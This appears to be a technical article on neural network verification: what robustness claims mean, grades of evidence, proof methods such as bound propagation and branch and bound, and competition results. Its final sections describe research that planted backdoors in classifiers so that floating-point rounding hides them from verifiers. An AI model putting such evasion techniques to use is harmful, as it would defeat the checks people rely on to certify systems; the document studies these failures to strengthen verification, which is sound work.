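# Grades of guarantee in neural network verification claims

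## What a robustness claim says, and five kinds of evidence for it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Many networks are classifiers, which take an input such as the pixels of a photograph, compute a score for each possible class and output the class with the highest score. Classifiers that do well on ordinary test data can still go wrong on inputs that someone has altered very slightly. These inputs are called adversarial examples, and the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) credits Szegedy and colleagues with discovering them.

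Neural network verification tries to prove mathematically that no such alteration exists within stated limits, or to find one. Many of its methods come from the older field of proving that computer programs meet their specifications. Since 2020 an annual contest, VNN-COMP, has compared the available tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list thirteen tools and more than 3,600 verification problems for the latest round.

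Papers and tools call networks "robust", "certified" or "verified" on evidence of very different strength. The evidence may be a proof about infinitely many inputs, a few thousand random trials, or a search that found no counterexample. To compare these kinds of evidence, we need to state exactly what claim they are supposed to support.

### The claim

Take one test input whose correct class is known. At any input x, the margin is

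margin(x) = score of the correct class at x − highest score of any other class at x.

The margin is positive when the network classifies x correctly and negative when another class scores higher. For ties, *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) requires a margin above zero, while *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) accepts zero as safe.

The perturbation set contains the inputs the claim covers, usually all those within a distance epsilon of the test input. The most common distance is the largest change in any single coordinate. For an image, this allows every pixel to rise or fall by up to epsilon at once. A statement that a network "is robust" is incomplete without epsilon. Meng and colleagues point out that a negligible epsilon provides little information about a network's real robustness, while a very large one includes inputs that should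 be classified differently.

The robustness claim is then that the margin is positive for every input in the perturbation set. An input in the set with a margin of zero or less is a counterexample, and a single counterexample refutes the claim. The claim is local, meaning that it concerns one test input and its surroundings, so a paper that reports results on a thousand test images covers a thousand separate claims.

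*SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), restates the claim as the optimisation problem of finding the smallest margin in the set and checking its sign. The claim can be settled without computing the exact minimum. Proof methods compute a provable lower bound on the minimum, and the claim holds if that bound is above zero. Attacks look for an input with a negative margin, which refutes the claim because the margin of any input in the set is an upper bound on the minimum.

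### Sound, complete and unknown

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a perturbation set and a property, and returns one of three answers, which *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) labels holds, violated and unknown. Competition tools print "unsat" for holds and "sat" for violated because the specification file describes a counterexample. "Unsat" is short for "unsatisfiable" and means that no input fits that description.

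A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proven when the property is false. It answers "unknown" when it has neither a proof nor a counterexample, either because time ran out or because its calculations were too coarse. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) gives the standard example. Suppose a verifier has computed a lower and an upper bound on the margin over the whole set of inputs. If the lower bound is above zero, the property holds. If the upper bound is below zero, every input in the set is a counterexample. If zero lies between the two, the result is inconclusive, and the network may be robust on the whole set or fail on much of it.

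VNN-COMP's scoring encourages tools to answer "unknown" rather than guess. Ladner and colleagues report that a correct answer earns ten points, "unknown" earns none and a wrong answer loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than fifteen times in sixteen. But the organisers generally do not know the true answers. When tools disagree, a tool that claims a violation has to produce a counterexample that passes a check. If it cannot, the organisers accept the answer "holds". A tool that gives a false proof therefore loses no points if nobody finds a counterexample.

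The word "complete" is less settled. More commonly, a verifier is complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. In the other sense, it is complete if it always ends with a definite answer. Liu and colleagues use the first sense in their introduction, but their later definition requires that the solver never return "unknown" and never report a false violation. Boetius and colleagues require a complete verifier to find a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time.

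For a sound verifier that always finishes, the two senses are nearly the same. If it always gives a correct, definite answer, it proves every true property. The only difference is that a verifier that proves every true property might still return "unknown" on some false ones.

The two definitions of completeness differ greatly for unsound tools. Szász and colleagues observe that an attack, meaning a heuristic search for counterexamples, is complete under the common definition if it answers "robust" whenever it finds none, because it then gives the right answer on every true property. It is also unsound, because it gives the same answer when it misses a counterexample that exists. Under the definition of Boetius and colleagues, the same attack is incomplete because it never produces a proof. The common definition also counts a program that always prints "robust" as complete, so completeness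 in this sense is informative only if the tool is sound.

An attack that answers "unknown" when it finds no counterexample is sound, since it never declares anything proven. But *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reserves "unsound" for methods that can only show some false properties to be false, including such attacks. When a paper calls a method unsound, it is worth checking whether the method gives wrong answers or just cannot prove anything.

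### Five grades of evidence

In the 2026 competition, the same answer can rest on different kinds of evidence, and the scoring rules put them all in a single category. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, computes limits on the network's output and, where these are too coarse, splits the problem into cases and tries again. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, runs an attack, then computes limits without splitting, and returns "unknown" if they are not enough. The NNV team's entry includes a mode built on conformal prediction, a statistical technique, for which the team claims only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox samples the network, searches for its most extreme outputs and answers "unsat" if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

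The table sorts this evidence into five grades. The middle column gives the strongest claim each grade supports when everything has gone as intended.

| Grade | Sentence it licenses | What can make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete proof | "No input in the perturbation set changes the class." If the property is false, the verifier can establish that too, given enough time. | A bug in the verifier or in a solver it calls; a difference between the network in exact arithmetic and the network as a computer runs it in floating point. |
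| Sound but incomplete proof | The same sentence, when the proof succeeds. When it fails: "This method cannot tell." | The same bugs and arithmetic. Readers also go wrong when they take "cannot tell" for "not robust". |
| Probabilistically sound certificate | "No input in the perturbation set changes the class, and this procedure issues a false certificate with probability at most alpha." | An unlucky draw, at a rate of up to alpha for each claim; a reader who applies the certificate to a different classifier from the one it covers. |
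| Sampled claim | With an error bound: "At 95% confidence, at most this share of inputs fails." Without one: "Of the inputs we sampled, this many failed." | An unlucky sample; inputs in use that follow a different distribution from the sampled ones; a reader who turns a small share into none. |
| Attack that found nothing | "This attack, with these settings, found no counterexample." | A faulty attack. The sentence is otherwise safe, and the error lies in going from there to "robust". |

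The table uses probability in two ways. A probabilistically sound certificate makes a worst-case claim about every input in the set, and the chance of error comes from the procedure's own random draws. Under Li and colleagues' definition, if a counterexample exists, the procedure must answer "not verified" with probability at least 1 − alpha, for instance 99.9%, whatever the input. Randomized smoothing, which certifies a classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, is the best-known procedure of this type. A sampled claim also has a chance of error, but it concerns only the share of inputs that fail, so raising the confidence from 95% to 99.999% does not make it a claim about every input.

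Authors' terms do not always make the difference clear. *Sciduction*, a 2012 paper on verifying and synthesising systems, calls a verifier probabilistically sound if it is sound with high probability. Boetius and colleagues use "probably sound" for methods whose proofs are valid only with a preset probability, but the statements being proved are themselves about probabilities, such as the chance that a network's output is unsafe. Their own algorithm computes bounds on that chance that hold with certainty, so it gives a real proof, but of a claim about a share of inputs. The tool PROVERO, introduced in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020), runs tests until it can establish a probabilistic property at a set confidence, and its developers call the results certificates of robustness. For all these results, it matters whether the claim is about every input or about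 at most a given share of inputs.

### Two small networks

A classifier with two inputs is small enough to check by hand. Let the test input be (0, 0) and epsilon be 1, so the perturbation set is the square where x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1. Let s = x1 + x2, which ranges from −2 to 2. The networks use the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

Network A has the margin

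A(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1).

Interval arithmetic, the proof method that needs the least computation, carries lower and upper bounds through each step of the calculation. ReLU(s) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(s − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so the margin lies between 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5 and 0.5 + 2 − 0 = 2.5. This range includes zero, so the answer is unknown.

Interval arithmetic is coarse here because it handles each unit separately and ignores that both depend on the same s. An output of −0.5 would require ReLU(s) to be 0, which means s is at most 0, and ReLU(s − 1) to be 1, which means s is 2. No input does both. Bunel and colleagues use a toy network with the same problem. Its output is −ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s), with both inputs between −2 and 2, and the task is to prove that the output stays above −5. Interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of −8, although the true minimum is −4.

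Splitting into cases recovers the connection. Each of Network A's two units is either on or off, which makes four combinations, and one of them (the unit on s off, the unit on s − 1 on) is impossible. In the remaining three the margin is a simple expression:

- If s is at most 0, both units are off and the margin is 0.5.
- If s lies between 0 and 1, only the unit on s is on, and the margin is 0.5 + s, which is at least 0.5.
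- If s is above 1, both units are on, and the margin is 0.5 + s − (s − 1) = 1.5.

The minimum is 0.5, and the claim holds for every point of the square. A complete verifier does the same thing automatically, but the number of combinations can double with each additional unit, which is why incomplete methods exist.

Network B has one more unit:

B(x) = A(x) − 20 ReLU(s − 1.9).

Up to s = 1.9 the two networks are identical. Beyond that, B's margin drops from 1.5, reaches zero at s = 1.975 and ends at −0.5 in the corner (1, 1). The inputs that fail form a triangle in that corner with two sides of length 0.025. Its area is 0.0003125, which is 1/12,800 of the square's area of 4. Network B is therefore not robust on this set, and the kinds of evidence differ in what they show about this failure.

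Interval arithmetic returns a range from −2.5 to 2.5 and the answer "unknown". It also returned "unknown" for Network A, where the claim is true.

Random sampling can easily miss so small a target. The probability that 10,000 points drawn uniformly from the square all miss the triangle is (1 − 0.000078125) to the power 10,000, or about 46%. Reducing that to 5% takes about 38,000 points. Two inputs are a very easy case. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in VNN-COMP have five, and the same cut across the corner of a five-dimensional cube would remove about 2.5 parts in a trillion of its volume.

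A gradient attack searches more cleverly. It starts at a random point, works out in which direction the margin falls fastest, takes a step that way without leaving the square, and repeats. In most of the square this is no help with Network B:

- Below s = 0 and between s = 1 and s = 1.9 the margin is flat, so the attack has no direction to follow and stays put.
- Between s = 0 and s = 1 the margin rises with s, so the attack moves away from the failing corner.
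- Above s = 1.9 the slope leads straight into the corner.

Only 0.125% of the square lies above s = 1.9, so an attack with 20 random starts misses the counterexample with probability 0.99875 to the power 20, or about 97.5%. A single start is sixteen times as likely to find it as a single random sample, but reducing the risk of a miss to 5% would take about 2,400 starts. More generally, Bunel and colleagues point out that gradient descent provides no way to tell whether the point where it stops is the lowest one.

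The spike in this network was put in by hand, but Zhou and colleagues have shown that trained networks can have similar hidden failures. They trained networks to misclassify chosen points while resisting attacks everywhere else, and kept 206 of these planted counterexamples, in 26 networks, that a stronger attack had also failed to find. They had to keep the margin at the planted points close to zero, because a larger margin made the points easier for attacks to find. Since the failures were planted deliberately, the benchmark doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them.

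A complete verifier can handle Network B with one more case, s above 1.9, in which the margin is 1.5 − 20(s − 1.9). The margin falls as s grows, so its minimum is at the largest possible s, and the verifier returns the corner (1, 1). Anyone can check the answer by running the network there, which gives 0.5 + 2 − 1 − 2 = −0.5.

Suppose, though, that somebody has only the 10,000 samples, and that none of them found a failure. If the samples were drawn independently, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of the square fails. This bound is correct for Network B, where the real share is 0.0078%, and the same data would support the same bound for Network A, where the real share is zero. A user whose inputs are spread evenly over the square can rely on the bound. It gives no protection against someone who can choose the input, because that person can choose (1, 1).

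## Proofs: complete verifiers and sound but incomplete ones

Ruling out failures as small as the corner of Network B requires proving a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. Proof methods differ in how close this bound comes to the true minimum and in how much computation they need.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation applies the interval arithmetic of the previous section to a whole network. A typical network alternates between layers that compute weighted sums and layers of ReLUs. Suppose each value x_j entering a weighted sum lies within r_j of a midpoint c_j. Then the sum

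z = w1 x1 + w2 x2 + … + b

lies within |w1| r1 + |w2| r2 + … of its value at the midpoints. The verifier computes this range for every unit, applies the ReLU to both ends and passes the results to the next layer. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

The method is sound because each range contains every value the unit can take on the perturbation set. It is incomplete because, as with Network A, it allows combinations of values that no single input produces. In a deep network, this slack in one layer also widens the ranges in the next.

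Developers can reduce the slack by training networks to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which the same network design is trained separately with an ordinary method and with two methods meant to make verification easier, one of them based on interval bounds.

### Linear bound propagation

CROWN and DeepPoly, two closely related methods, keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLU needs an approximation. Let z be the value entering a ReLU, and suppose that earlier bounds show it to lie between l and u. There are three cases:

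- If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and outputs z.
- If u is at most 0, the unit is always off and outputs 0.
- If l is below 0 and u is above 0, the unit is unstable, and the method encloses the ReLU between two lines.

For an unstable unit the lines are

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α is any number from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin with slope α. In their usual form, CROWN and DeepPoly set α to 1 if u is larger than |l|, and to 0 otherwise. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid line, so the bound remains sound even if the ascent stops early.

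The verifier then works backwards from the margin. Where a unit's output enters with a positive weight, it substitutes the lower line, and where the weight is negative, the upper line. Once it has gone through all the layers, it has a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the margin on the perturbation set:

margin(x) ≥ a1 x1 + a2 x2 + … + c.

If each coordinate can move by up to epsilon, the smallest value of the right-hand side is its value at the test input minus epsilon × (|a1| + |a2| + …).

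In Network A, the unit on s has a range from −2 to 2 and a positive weight, so its lower line is αs. The unit on s − 1 has a range from −3 to 1 and a negative weight, so its upper line is (s + 2)/4. Together they give

A(x) ≥ 0.5 + αs − (s + 2)/4 = (α − 0.25)s.

With α = 0, the bound is −0.5, the same as from interval arithmetic. With α = 1, it is worse, falling to −1.5 at s = −2. The best choice, α = 0.25, cancels s and gives a bound of exactly 0. This does not prove a positive margin, so the answer is again "unknown".

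No other choice of lines for the individual units would help. At s = 0 the second unit outputs 0, but its upper line allows 0.5, which would make the margin 0. The method cannot rule out this combination, although no input produces it.

The distance between the best such bound and the true minimum is the relaxation gap. Rosen (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, blames this gap for the overly conservative guarantees of both linear methods and semidefinite ones, which optimise over matrices and take more computation. An exact formulation exists but is too hard to solve in general. Rosen's intermediate method gave consistently tighter bounds than the standard semidefinite method and often matched the exact answer. It is still a relaxation, so if it fails to prove a property, the property may or may not hold.

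### Exact encodings

Exact methods describe the ReLU without approximating it. For a unit with input z and output y, either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, works with these cases directly. It first ignores the ReLUs and uses the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, to find values that satisfy all the linear constraints. It then tries to repair units whose values satisfy neither case, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repairs keep failing.

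MIPVerify turns the same choice into a variable d that must be 0 or 1. For an unstable unit it adds the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l(1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces y = z, and d = 0 forces y = 0. A general-purpose integer programming solver can then search for the smallest margin. If the solver lets d take fractional values, the constraints reduce to y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and the upper line from the previous method. Tight values of l and u therefore help exact methods too. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses an integer encoding on smaller networks and takes the ranges from α-CROWN.

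König's *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025) lists Reluplex, its successor Marabou, and MIPVerify as complete. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network violates a property of this type is NP-complete, so no known complete verifier avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

For a competition benchmark, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random 3-SAT problems, logic puzzles in which the task is to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. He converted each puzzle into a network with a single hidden layer that has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could settle every such network quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

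### Branch and bound

The strongest current tools combine fast bounds with exact case-splitting. A branch-and-bound verifier starts by computing a lower bound for the whole perturbation set. If the bound is not above zero, the verifier picks an unstable unit and splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. In each case that unit is linear, so it needs no approximating lines, and the ranges of other units often shrink. The verifier computes new bounds, discards the cases it has proven, and splits the rest again. It also runs the network on promising inputs to look for a counterexample.

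Network A needs a single split, on the unit that receives s:

- If s is at most 0, this unit is off. The other unit receives at most −1, so it is off too, and the margin is exactly 0.5.
- If s is at least 0, this unit outputs s. The other unit's range is now −1 to 1, so its upper line becomes s/2, and the margin is at least 0.5 + s − s/2, which is never below 0.5.

Both halves are proven, and the gap has disappeared even though one unit is still unstable in the second half. Enumerating every on/off combination would have required checking four cases.

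The same split settles Network B. Its first half is identical. In the second half, the extra unit receives values from −1.9 to 0.1, so its upper line is 0.05s. After multiplication by 20, the lower bound on the margin becomes 0.5 − s/2, which is lowest at s = 2, the corner (1, 1). Running the network there gives a margin of −0.5, so the verifier has found a counterexample.

Branch and bound must end, because a network with n unstable units has at most 2 to the power n combinations of on and off. Once every unit is fixed, the network is linear on that piece, and a linear program finds its exact minimum there, provided the program includes the conditions that define the piece, such as s ≥ 0. The pieces together cover the perturbation set, so proving the property on every piece proves it for the set. In exact arithmetic, branch and bound is therefore sound and complete for ReLU networks. In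 practice, rounding and programming errors have both led verifiers to wrong answers.

A verifier can also split the inputs, cutting the perturbation set into smaller boxes. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, does this on smaller problems and splits ReLUs on larger networks. Input splitting works best with few inputs, since halving the range of each of 3,072 pixel values once would create 2 to the power 3,072 boxes. Unlike ReLU splitting, it may never finish, because if the smallest margin is exactly zero, the bounds can approach zero without ever reaching it.

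Much of the work on these tools goes into choosing good splits. One of the verifiers König tested quickly computes bounds for each possible split and picks the split with the tightest bounds. α,β-CROWN also adds extra constraints, called cutting planes, that rule out impossible combinations of values, and computes its bounds on a graphics processor.

### What each answer licenses

A "holds" verdict covers every input in the perturbation set, and therefore any smaller epsilon around the same test input, but not a larger one. A proof from interval arithmetic gives the same guarantee as one from branch and bound, because completeness affects how often a verifier succeeds but doesn't make its proofs stronger.

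A "violated" result comes with an input that anyone can check by running the network, but the check can give different answers on different machines. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another because the machines rounded differently. For 2026 the organisers specified the software that runs the check and required the input to lie exactly within the perturbation set. If the network's output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers do not use the result to overrule another tool's proof.

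A "holds" result has no equally simple check. A reader who doubts it has to trust the verifier or run a different one. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of requiring tools to output proofs that a separate program could check.

An "unknown" result means the verifier reached no conclusion, so the network may or may not be robust. The result can depend on how the network is written. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that stable units become unstable, without changing the function the network computes. The same properties therefore hold for both versions, but the rewritten one is harder to verify. A verifier can prove a property of the original network and run out of time on the rewritten one.

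### When the time runs out

PyRAT's developers call their tool complete for ReLU networks because it always returns true or false "given enough time". In practice users set a time limit, and a complete verifier that reaches it returns "unknown", as an incomplete one can.

Ladner and colleagues report an experiment in which Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with a method designed to make networks provably robust. Kaulen then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a fairly generous limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out, and the share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% depending on the network.

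Timeouts on this scale can hide which of two networks is more robust. Two of the six were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with an epsilon of 2/255, about two brightness levels out of 255. They differ in width:

| Network | Proven robust | Timed out | Robust if every timeout is a true property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wider | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

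The standard network's proven share is almost six points higher than the wider network's. But the wider network could be robust on more images overall if it is robust on most of the images where the verifier timed out. The experiment cannot settle which network is more robust, and readers could not tell this from a table that listed only the proven shares.

### How far proofs reach today

VNN-COMP 2025 had 16 benchmarks in its regular track, the set that at least half of the participating teams voted to include. Kaulen and colleagues credit the winner, α,β-CROWN, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The problems varied widely in size:

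| 2025 benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s |

Some networks in the regular track were much larger, with up to 68 million parameters, but their size is misleading. The three benchmarks that included networks of more than 10 million parameters let at most 308 inputs vary, and two of them let no more than five vary. Among the benchmarks with thousands of varying inputs, the largest network had 7.4 million parameters. The time limits also partly reflect the contest's budget. The original collision-avoidance runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, but the organisers chose a limit of 116 seconds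 so that the benchmark would fit into six hours.

The 2026 contest in Lisbon had a larger regular track, with 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won again, settling about 94% of the problems with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Because of the new benchmarks, the totals for the two years are a poor measure of progress. One new benchmark uses VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and its properties allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to every pixel.

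The 94% also depends on which problems people submitted. Almost a third of them came from safeNLP, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 units. Other benchmarks favor harder problems. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, excludes those that plain CROWN could already prove. The 94% is specific to this collection, so it would not apply to a user's own network.

SuperSimple, the baseline that computes bounds without splitting, gives a rough idea of what the search adds. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% of the winner's number, but only 544 proofs, 27% of the winner's. The comparison is loose because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the organisers counted its results on 17 benchmarks, compared with 24 for the winner. Still, one would expect a wider gap for proofs, because a counterexample needs only one input and a proof has to cover all of them.

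Competitors also tune their tools to the benchmarks, which ordinary users seldom do. König tested eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers from earlier verification research. Three of the verifiers ran on graphics processors. On ReLU networks for handwritten digits, at least one of these three solved 2,308 of 2,500 problems, but only 948 were solved by all three. König concludes that the best verifiers complement one another, so an "unknown" from one complete verifier is often a reason to try another.

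## Tests of verifiers that claim to be sound

A tool can implement a sound proof method and still return "holds" for a network that has a counterexample. The program may contain a bug. Its rounding may turn a bound slightly below zero into one slightly above it. Or the result may be correct for the mathematical function that the tool analysed, but not for the deployed network, which computes something different because it also rounds. Fixing one of these problems usually doesn't fix the other two.

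### Bugs

Developers mostly look for false proofs by comparing several verifiers on the same problem, which works only when one of them finds a counterexample. One result in VNN-COMP 2023 escaped this check. The α,β-CROWN team had contributed a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier. Zhou and colleagues report that Marabou answered "holds" on 100% of the benchmark and that no participating tool found a counterexample to any of its problems. The organisers' report later described Marabou's result as unsound because of problems in how the tool used an external solver.

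SoundnessBench, the collection of networks with 206 planted counterexamples, removes the need for a second tool because "holds" is known to be the wrong answer to each of these problems. Its designers kept the networks small, with 10 to 75 input values, so that verifiers would get far enough to make a mistake. They also included 260 problems without planted counterexamples, so that developers could not assume every property was false. They ran four verifiers, some in more than one version or setting, with a limit of 100 seconds per problem.

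| Verifier | False proofs among the 206 problems | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Vision transformers; a network with a smooth activation function (tanh) |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting units | 10 | Networks with average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | Networks with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting units | 10 | Networks with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | Networks with average pooling |
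| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | Does not support vision transformers |
| PyRAT | 0 | Does not support these vision transformers |

The α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT errors had the same cause. Both tools compute their bounds with a software library called auto_LiRPA, which mishandled some average-pooling layers. These layers slide a small window across an image and output the average of the values inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when a network used a different step. The two tools therefore agreed on false answers, so NeuralSAT was not an independent check on α,β-CROWN in these cases. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect that its errors come from its connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, but nobody has found the exact cause.

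The two zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they seem. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately put errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large a bug had to be before the benchmark exposed it. In one test, they made the tools shrink the perturbation set and the ranges inside the network, and neither tool gave a false proof until the reduction reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network. In another, the tools randomly discarded some of the cases that branch and bound creates, and the first false proof appeared when they discarded 38% to 45%. A tool with a smaller bug could pass the whole benchmark.

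Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, took the opposite approach and built networks that are robust by construction. One of their designs uses pairs of units, ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), where b is larger than c. This difference is never negative, so a network that adds such pairs to a positive constant always has a positive margin. Network A is a small example, with b = 0, c = −1 and a constant of 0.5. The proof takes one line of algebra, but the problem can be very hard for a verifier that bounds each unit separately.

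The researchers ran five verifiers on 225 robust problems, and several wrongly answered "violated" on some of them. They attribute many of these wrong answers to numerical tolerances, the small errors a tool allows when checking whether a number meets a limit. For example, they used an integer programming solver to compute the exact distance at which a network first fails, and then set epsilon to 0.999 times that distance. A number of verifiers then wrongly reported counterexamples. The "robust" labels in this test are less certain than those that follow from algebra, because they depend on a solver that also rounds.

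They also tried the reverse, setting epsilon slightly larger than the exact distance so that a counterexample had to exist. A popular verifier returned "holds" on some of these problems because of a bug involving properties with several alternatives, such as "class 2 wins, or class 3 wins, or class 4 wins". To prove robustness, a verifier has to rule out every alternative. The developers have fixed the bug.

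### Rounding inside the verifier

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits: 24 in the 32-bit format and 53 in the 64-bit format. After each operation, the processor rounds the result to a number that the format can store. Szász and colleagues illustrate the effect with the sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, whose exact value is 1:

- **In 64-bit arithmetic**, 2^24 + 1 is 16,777,217. This needs 25 binary digits, which fit, and subtracting 2^24 gives 1.
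- **In 32-bit arithmetic**, the format can store only even numbers just above 2^24. The number 16,777,217 lies halfway between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, and the standard rule for ties selects 16,777,216. Subtracting 2^24 gives 0.

The order also matters. If the computer calculates 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 instead, it gets 1 in both formats.

Errors like this are usually tiny compared with the numbers in a network, but they can still change a verifier's answer. The answer depends on whether a bound is above or below zero, and the true minimum margin can be arbitrarily close to zero.

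Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases systematically. They trained one classifier on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10 photographs, and randomly chose 32 test images for each that MIPVerify had proven robust. They attacked each image on five implementations of the network, which differed in how they carried out its convolutions, the weighted sums that image classifiers compute over small patches. For each image they proceeded as follows:

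1. They darkened the image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, so that the smallest margin in the perturbation set was barely above zero.
2. They used MIPVerify to find an input in the set where the margin was close to that minimum.
3. They added random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of this input and kept the ones that lowered the margin, as computed by the implementation under attack.

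They found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases, while the other four implementations failed in between 8 and 18 each. MIPVerify had made the same claims about the same images for every implementation, so many of the failures must come from how the deployed network computes its output.

The search moved the images to the edge of what MIPVerify could prove. Jia and Rinard prove that such images exist for any continuous network that is robust on at least one input and does not put every input in the same class. The experiment shows that an attacker can find false claims, but it doesn't show how often they occur on ordinary images.

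Incomplete verifiers are somewhat harder to fool because their bounds are looser. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust, but none of the darkened ones. To fool it, Jia and Rinard had to design the network as well as the input. CROWN merges layers whose units are always on into a single layer, which gives slightly different numbers from running the layers one after another. Jia and Rinard built a network in which a decisive unit only just stays off according to CROWN's calculation. All five implementations misclassified some input for which CROWN had ruled out misclassification.

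Zombori and colleagues attacked the verifier's arithmetic more directly in 2021 by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, in a network where rounding errors in the verifier's solver would hide it. Szász and colleagues later tried ten verifier configurations on this network. Three of them, MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, certified it as robust, five detected the backdoor, and two produced no result. All the tools that failed rely on numerical optimisation in some form, which the attack targets.

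### Rounding in the deployed network

A verifier might avoid all rounding errors of its own and still be wrong about the deployed network. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the exact, real-valued output, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed program can produce.

Theoretical soundness doesn't guarantee practical soundness, and a sum of three constants, 1, 1 and 2^24, is enough to prove it. Suppose a verifier uses interval arithmetic and always rounds its lower bound down and its upper bound up. If it adds 1 + 1 first and then adds 2^24, 32-bit floating point can represent every result exactly, so the verifier returns a range that contains only the exact answer, 16,777,218. A deployed program might start with 2^24 instead. Adding each 1 then gives 2^24 again after rounding, so the program returns 16,777,216, which is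 outside the range that the verifier proved.

In practice, the order of additions varies with the processor, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). Szász and colleagues used this to build backdoors that respond to the computing environment, whatever the input. They gave a digit classifier extra units that compute a sum of constants. If the sum comes out a certain way, the network moves each class score to the neighbouring class. Activating the backdoor reduces the classifier's accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%.

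They ran ten verifier configurations on the first 100 test images for each backdoored network. In the table, H is a power of two so large that, at the precision the backdoor targets, H + 1 rounds to H. The third column follows from the exact value of the sum.

| Backdoor | Sum | Network in exact arithmetic | Where the backdoor was active | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
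| Precision | H + 1 − H | Normal | In 32-bit deployment | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | H + 1 − H, fifteen times in a row, with H in four equal parts | Backdoor active | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 512 copies of 2/512, then H − H | Normal | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 512 ones, then H − H | Normal | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

A configuration that missed a backdoor typically proved 94 to 97 of the 100 images robust, about as many as for the original network.

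The third column accounts for much of this pattern. The Order1 network misbehaves in exact arithmetic, so a theoretically sound verifier should reject it, and all ten configurations did. The other three networks behave normally in exact arithmetic, so a "holds" answer is correct for the mathematical network but wrong for some possible deployment. The four configurations that rejected Order2 did not consider the deployment either. Szász and colleagues attribute those rejections to luck, such as wider ranges that happened to include the bad value.

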